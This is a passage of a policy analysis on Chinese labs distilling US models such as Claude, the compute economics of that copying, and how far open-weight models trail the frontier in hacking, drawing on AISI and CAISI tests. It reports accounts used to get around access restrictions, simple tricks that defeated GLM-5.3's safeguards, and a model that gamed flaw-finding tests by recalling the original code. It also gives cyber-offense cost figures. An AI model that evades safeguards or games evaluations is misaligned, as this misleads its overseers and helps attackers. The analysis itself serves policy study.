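The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show who copied most intensively. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached almost 80 million exchanges in three months.

Anthropic had already given a much lower figure for Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. According to iTnews' *Anthropic alleges Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of the letter, Alibaba's operators generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day. The two periods share five weeks, so adding the figures would count some traffic twice. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million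 exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June. They would have averaged 2.2 million a day, which is more than triple the earlier rate and compatible with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported in September. But the letter's count may have been incomplete, and Anthropic may have later traced more of the May traffic to Alibaba.

The number of exchanges can also differ from the number of training examples. Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data and, according to Anthropic, used it for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. That arrangement also reduces the load on a laboratory's own chips, which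 may have been part of the appeal for companies that struggle to serve all their users. The table's counts exclude the Claude transcripts that SenseTime bought from data vendors and used for training.

### The compute needed to copy

Anthropic concluded from the February campaigns that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. "Executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips," it wrote, so a shortage of chips limits copying as well as ordinary training.

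The formula *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* gives a rough test. Suppose an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges then amount to about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, and a student that uses 30 billion parameters for each token needs

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

for one pass through all of them. That is about 0.01% of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about a day and a half.

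The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is a guess, and probably low for coding sessions. The day after Anthropic's February post, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, published a higher estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The next table applies his range to Alibaba's later and much larger campaign.

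| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | FLOP for one pass | Share of a 5 × 10²⁶ run | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 5.4 × 10²² | 0.01% | 1.6 days |
| 10,000 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10²³ | 0.05% | 8 days |
| 25,000 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 6.8 × 10²³ | 0.14% | 20 days |

Public training sets suggest something in between. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,355 tokens. The sizes listed in RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* imply averages of about 500 tokens for Tülu 3, an instruction-following set from 2024, and about 8,000 for OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025. Exchanges in long agent sessions can be much longer, but each request usually repeats the session so far, so counting every token overstates how much new text there is to train on. Even with 25,000 tokens per exchange and a student model that uses 100 billion parameters per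 token, one training pass takes less than half a percent of the frontier run's compute.

A laboratory would not need to train on every exchange it collected. At its peak rate, Alibaba could collect in under seven hours as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its six student models. Anthropic says it obtained significant improvements in its own distillation research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

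The laboratory needs only money to get the answers. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 3 × 10¹¹ tokens cost $4.5 million, which a large technology company can easily afford.

So for supervised training, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's text, Anthropic's claim looks wrong. If stricter enforcement cut the thousand H100s in the example to 500, copying would take about a day and a half longer. By comparison, halving a rival's largest run in the first section's example delayed independent training by up to 4.6 months.

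The claim holds up better for another use that Anthropic describes, in which some laboratories had Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for training their own models by reinforcement learning. Claude supplies the tasks and perhaps the grading, but the student model has to make the attempts itself. Lambert points out in Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning and that another model's attempts cannot replace them.

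Two supervised passes through the 4.3 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 project would take roughly 1,300 GPU-hours for a model of R1's size, at 40% of peak speed. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, more than 70 times as much. A thousand chips could do that in about four days, so export controls would hardly have prevented it. But developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning considerably, and a model produces far more text when attempting a long software task than a school mathematics problem.

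A chip shortage therefore restricts a laboratory's ability to pre-train a base model before distillation and to improve the student by trial and error afterwards, but it barely restricts the distillation itself. Export controls may even encourage distillation, because they leave laboratories with money that they cannot spend on chips. Lambert calls access to a stronger model one of the few other ways for such a laboratory to get more compute, and a much easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay for the answer to a hard question once and then reuse it in training.

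Anthropic also argues that if Chinese models improve quickly because they learn from American ones, their success is no evidence that chip controls have failed. This is a reasonable point about causes, but it doesn't change the length of the delay, which ends when a rival has the capability, whether by copying or by inventing the method itself. The cause does matter for policy, because further chip restrictions achieve little while copying remains the fastest way to catch up.

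### Who else has reported it

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a stake in how the public reads these numbers. In the June letter, it asked Congress to penalise them and to "close loopholes" that give Chinese laboratories access to advanced US chips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

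The company bases its attributions on evidence that outsiders cannot check, such as network addresses and account data. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, it says, other companies reported seeing the same actors.

Other American developers have also reported distillation of their models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, collects several of these reports. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain model outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Google reported attempts on its Gemini models,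 one of which involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. That is far fewer than in Alibaba's campaign, but a hundred times the number of examples in the s1 experiment. All three companies sell models or have invested in a company that does, so they share Anthropic's interest to some extent.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. They listed the models each company had used. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's reports, which add Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies therefore seem to have had sources besides Anthropic, but they also relied on AI companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they cite company disclosures, and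 the agencies' description of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches Anthropic's from February.

The advisory does not confirm Anthropic's volumes either. The agencies report billions of tokens over millions of exchanges for all American models since late 2024. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, those in Anthropic's September report alone would total 380 billion tokens. For Z.ai, the agencies report billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges for Z.ai would come to about 7 billion tokens at the same average, which is consistent with the agencies' figure.

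SecureWorld's summary of the advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models and lists GPT-5 among the teacher models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $15,000, so queries on the scale the agencies describe would add little to that figure. The omission is large only if DeepSeek's costs include what American companies spent on building the teacher models.

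The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. It also reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

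The best evidence from outside the American industry comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which The Straits Times published in November 2026. Many of these documents openly describe distillation from American models. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper, written partly at the delivery company Meituan, describes using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate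 programming agents.

These projects are thousands of times smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges. The documents show that Chinese companies and universities regularly train on American output, but they don't show anyone using fraudulent accounts. Chinese government policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though Reuters found no instruction to copy American models. When US officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

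It now seems hard to dispute that distillation from American models is widespread, and several accusers name the same companies. But Anthropic is the only source for the number of exchanges with Claude.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The joint advisory similarly describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026). But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

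Neither side offered a measurement of how much the campaigns helped. A proper measurement would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on Claude's outputs, and only the laboratories could run that experiment. Even a Just Security article that calls for sanctions concedes that a campaign's benefit is difficult to measure from outside.

Lambert has made the most detailed attempt to estimate distillation's effect, though he advocates open models and so isn't neutral either. In February he compared the 150 to 400 billion tokens that he attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot with the 20 billion in Olmo 3's supervised training set. He concluded that that much data could noticeably improve a model's later training stages, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He did not consider distillation a crucial factor in these laboratories' post-training,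 and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

By the summer, Lambert thought the effect of distillation was shrinking. *How distillation is used today* (2026) describes supervised training on a teacher's reasoning as the start of a long process. A laboratory then has to produce and filter more data and train the model further with a lot of reinforcement learning, which contributes a growing share of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which agrees with Apple's finding about the capacity gap. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared too late to have influenced Moonshot's Kimi K3, although the joint advisory names Fable 5 as one of K3's teachers.

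Lambert wrote both posts before Anthropic published its September counts, which weaken part of his case. He had dismissed DeepSeek's use of Claude because it involved so few samples. In July 2026 DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had reported for it in February. The new counts do not affect his argument about reinforcement learning, which does not depend on how much data a laboratory collects.

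The September counts also give weak evidence that copying from Claude is not the main cause of Chinese progress, because the laboratory that copied most does not seem to have the best large model. Alibaba collected more than six times as much as Moonshot and over 40 times as much as Zhipu. But in Lambert and Brand's podcast *Open models recap* (2026), recorded in July, Lambert did not expect Alibaba's next large Qwen model to be as much of a breakthrough as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. He rated Alibaba's small models more highly, and distillation tends to work best for small models. The evidence is weak because some of the traffic came too late to affect the models he was comparing, and the counts leave out everything the laboratories took from OpenAI and Google.

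On the podcast, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, also give other explanations for the narrowing gap. They believe that Chinese laboratories had much more compute than a year earlier, thanks to smuggled chips, data centres in countries such as Malaysia and growing domestic production. The laboratories serve few customers compared with OpenAI, which leaves more chips for research. Their teams concentrate on a single model, and the laboratories had begun to buy training data from outside suppliers. An engineer at Moonshot told Lambert that being behind also helps, because a follower does not have to find out which ideas work.

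The larger supply of chips is the most important explanation for export controls. If Lambert and Brand are right, part of the narrowing reflects weak enforcement, and stopping distillation would not affect that part. US officials point to both distillation and the supply of chips. Just Security cites one who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

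The gap may also have narrowed less than it appears. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

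Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to expect that copying of some kind plays a large part in how laboratories with little compute keep up. According to the paper, there is no reason why they should discover new methods faster than laboratories with more, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods. Those that keep up are therefore presumably replicating what others have found. But they can do that by reading papers and repeating experiments, without querying Claude.

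Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would temporarily set back some laboratories, mostly independent ones, because large technology companies have plenty of data of their own. No one has tested this prediction, but it suggests that ending distillation would affect China's overall position less than it would affect particular developers.

Distillation may contribute little to a model's overall standing and still supply most of one skill, so its effect on the general gap does not determine how much it shortens the delay for a fixed capability. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a laboratory enters an area where it has no training data and American models are far ahead. His example is a benchmark of research-level physics, but the reasoning applies equally to breaking into computers.

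Anthropic reports that Zhipu built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, and collected solutions from another American company's top model. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. It had first tried Anthropic's more heavily protected Fable model and given up.

Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result is plausible because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same reasoning as repairing one. If it holds for large models, a developer that blocks only requests about hacking will not stop others from copying much of the underlying ability from its model's ordinary coding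 work.

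## Hacking skills in open-weight models: how far they trail the frontier

An actor that cannot distil a strong model can wait until someone publishes the weights of a model with the capability it wants. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

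This *open-weight lag* is related to the delay that chip controls are meant to lengthen, but the lag is based on models' scores across many tasks, while the delay concerns one defined skill.

### How AISI read off the lag

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, which included exploiting flaws in software, working out what a compiled program does and breaking cryptography. It graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them: 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. Its score was its average success rate.

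AISI measures the lag by finding the leading closed models with a comparable score and counting the time between releases. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February. That is a lag of 131 days, or a little over four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

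AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model has to complete a chain of steps that each depend on the earlier ones. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

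V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of hacking skill even then. V4-Pro's lag on this cyber range must therefore be longer than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline estimate. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to take the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

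A lag in months does not measure how much weaker the open model is. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 appeared, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched the models from just before those jumps, which put it four months behind. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps as quickly.

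It also warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, since it had tested only hacking. A four-month lag on these tasks can't be used to predict when open-weight models will help someone design a pathogen.

### Measures of general ability

Epoch AI estimates the lag in general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

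For each day in the period, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They re-estimated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this generous standard, the average lag was four months. It would have been six if they had required the open model's score to be higher outright.

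Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter count, K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind on its release day. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released, so it would have reached 191 days by 28 May if none had followed. Epoch AI's averages include these waiting periods, whereas AISI measures from one release date to another and so records the lag when it is shortest.

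The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, uses a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 4 and solves it about 71% of the time. A new model does not have to be run on every old test, because the difficulty of each task is already known from other models' results.

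CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found, as AISI did, that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. CAISI used different tasks, so the agreement strengthens the finding. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level in general ability with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. It had previously put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in general ability. Both lags are longer than Epoch AI's average of four months, probably in part because Epoch AI defines catching up generously.

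### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and later tests

Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together before the weights came out and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best American models.

One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved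 it for none.

On the range "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in. Only four publicly released closed models had completed the range before. If the first to do so was one of the April models, the delay in completing the range at least once was less than four months. K3 is still less reliable than the two most reliable models, which succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

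Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, noted that nobody had independently verified these figures.

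Anthropic ran its own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had announced in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On this test, an open-weight model reached the level of Mythos Preview between four and five months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours restricted access, but the finding also suggests that Anthropic's own advantage was brief.

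Other testers found a wider gap. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In November the evaluation company Vals published results from tests on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED article, reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one organisation's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model met 27.

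Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in months also differ. NIST put it at around four months, The Straits Times reports, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates six to seven months using a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. Much of the disagreement may come from the date from which the lag is counted. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains Epoch's result as a match with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago". Counting back from mid-October gives March or April 2026, and counting back four months from GLM-5.3's announcement also gives April.

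| Source | Open-weight model | Skill tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | attack on a simulated network | over 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | attack on a simulated network | almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking benchmarks | 4 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | hacking | about 4 |
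| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | general ability | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general ability | 6 |
| Edwards and Emberson | best available each day, January to May 2026 | general ability | 4 (6 if stricter) |

### Reasons to think the gap is larger

Developers of open-weight models may train them harder for public benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that these models do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, and by 36 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The difference between the tests was smaller against Opus 4.8, which GLM-5.2 trailed by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and 19 on PortBench. The two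 tests also measure different skills, so keeping PortBench unpublished may not explain the whole difference.

When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, the model drew on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what the testers changed, in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that closed models do this too, so it inflates the measured skill of both and does not necessarily distort the lag between them. Such memory would not help an attacker find an unknown flaw, because the model would have no clean copy of the code to remember.

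Short tasks also understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier. GLM-5.2's lag was more than two months longer on the simulated network than on AISI's short tasks, and real break-ins are more like the simulated network. Even that network is easier to attack than a well-run company's systems, because nobody defends it and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

Measuring from a closed model's public release also makes the lag look shorter, because labs often have a capability for some time before they sell it.

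### Reasons to think it is smaller

All these measurements are of open-weight models as their developers published them. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, and GLM-5.3 shows how much that can add. Zhipu built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to further reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July (its later joint report with AISI gives 24%). Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August.

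So one more round of training could perhaps have turned the weights that anyone could download in June into a much more dangerous model. That round may have taken a lot of compute, though Zhipu has not said how much it used. Zhipu also had staff and practice environments that a criminal group would have to assemble. A government could more plausibly repeat this training in a few months.

AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also ran them through outside hosting companies, which sometimes compress models to save money. CAISI avoided this risk by running GLM-5.2 on servers it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce Zhipu's published scores.

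The comparison is also biased because AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, switched off. Ordinary customers get models that refuse much of this work. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's test of exploit building, and Anthropic found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated attempts. For an attacker who cannot get around the American safeguards, the open-weight model may be the first usable one, however far it trails in ability.

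Low reliability also matters less when attempts are cheap. At a one-in-ten chance of success, as K3 had on "The Last Ones", 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²²). A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 at list prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. In a real network the first failed attempts might alert the defenders, but an attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into can try another.

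Some biases make the lag look longer than it is and others make it look shorter, and nobody has measured most of them. A reasonable working estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skill by four to seven months in 2026. The lag is probably in the upper half of that range for long attacks and the lower half for single exploits.

### What a downloaded model needs to run

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them. A parameter stored with 8 bits takes one byte, so

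$$\text{memory in GB} = \text{parameters in billions} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of the original 16 without a noticeable loss. Compressing a model to 4 bits usually reduces its quality somewhat, unless the developer trained it for that.

The next table gives the smallest number of Nvidia chips needed to hold a model's weights, plus a rough allowance of 20% for the text the model is working on. It covers three types of chip, with 80, 141 and 288 GB of memory.

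| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Weights | With 20% extra | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 trillion | 4 | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 trillion | 8 | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 trillion | 4 | 1,500 GB | 1,800 GB | 23 | 13 | 7 |
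| 3 trillion | 8 | 3,000 GB | 3,600 GB | 45 | 26 | 13 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). By this calculation, it needs 12 H200s at 4 bits and 24 at 8 bits. Servers usually hold eight H200s, so an actor needs two servers at 4 bits or three at 8 bits. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, two servers cost $48 an hour. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, with about 700 billion parameters, fit on a single H200 server at 8 bits.

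Export controls cannot keep a government, or even a well-funded criminal group, from getting 16 chips, and approved Chinese customers can buy H200s legally. An actor outside China can rent the servers, or pay by the token to use an open-weight model on a hosting company's servers. A hosting company can watch for abuse and close accounts, but nobody can monitor a private server.

An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that pattern holds for hacking, a skill that first appears in a closed model would be available on rented servers after some months and on gaming computers perhaps half a year later, when chip controls could no longer restrict it.

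Using GLM-5.3 well still requires human help. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40, but an expert spent 20 minutes guiding it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) got GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

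### One attack or ten thousand

Chip limits matter more as the number of attacks grows. Take a model that uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a run of 100 million tokens takes

$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{8} = 8 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Generating text uses a chip much less efficiently than training does. If an H100 or H200 reaches 5% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes 44 chip-hours, or five to six hours on one eight-chip server. The actual time is probably shorter, because most of the 100 million tokens are text that the model rereads at each step, and a server can store and reuse much of the computation from earlier steps.

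Ten thousand such attempts in a week would take about 2,600 chips. Most criminal groups would have to rent or steal that much computing power, but it is a small share of what China has. Even the low American estimate of Huawei's 2025 production, 200,000 AI chips, is more than 70 times as many, though a Huawei chip is slower. A shortage of chips would therefore not stop a Chinese intelligence service from using a published model against thousands of targets.

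Commercial use takes far more chips than an attack. If ten million people each use 100,000 tokens a day of the same model for programming, the service needs around 19,000 chips running continuously. Several competing services, with larger models and heavier users, would need many times that. Export controls limit such services, and they also limit how many long practice attempts a laboratory can run to improve its next model. So after an open-weight release, the controls still help the United States keep its lead, even though they no longer delay the attack.

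### Who publishes the weights

Chinese laboratories, which chip controls restrict, published the strongest open-weight models in all these tests. Edwards and Emberson list an estimate of about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek V4-Pro, roughly a seventh of their figure for GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier (they call the GPT-5 figure speculative). With more chips, DeepSeek could presumably have published an equally strong model sooner. Chip controls thus lengthen the wait for such models even for criminals outside China, whom the controls were never meant to affect.

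It is uncertain how much export controls lengthen the delay. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, Moonshot's latest large model, Kimi K2, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 22 times less than GPT-5. By the delay formula, a laboratory that far behind needs 21 months to catch up if the compute requirement falls threefold a year and the compute used in its own runs doubles each year. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's index score after a little over eight months, close to the formula's result for a sixtyfold yearly fall. Moonshot may have had more compute than it used for K2, and the scores have wide error margins, but the comparison suggests that the fast estimates of the yearly fall, which include the effect of distillation, describe these laboratories better than the slow ones. At that pace, halving a laboratory's compute adds less than two months to the delay.

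Stopping one laboratory from publishing would not add much to the delay either. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. Between April and August 2026, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot each published a model that was, or might have been, the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. If Zhipu had not released GLM-5.2, Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3 would still have been available six weeks later.

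American and European developers, including Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and the French company Mistral, also publish weights. US export controls do not limit their supply of chips, but so far these developers have mostly published weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, five points below a Qwen model Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, more than a year after GPT-4 came out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier in December 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

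These Western models lag mainly because companies that can train frontier models usually prefer to sell access to them. That business decision can change much faster than a country's supply of chips.

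## gpt-oss and the attempt to release weights without a dangerous skill

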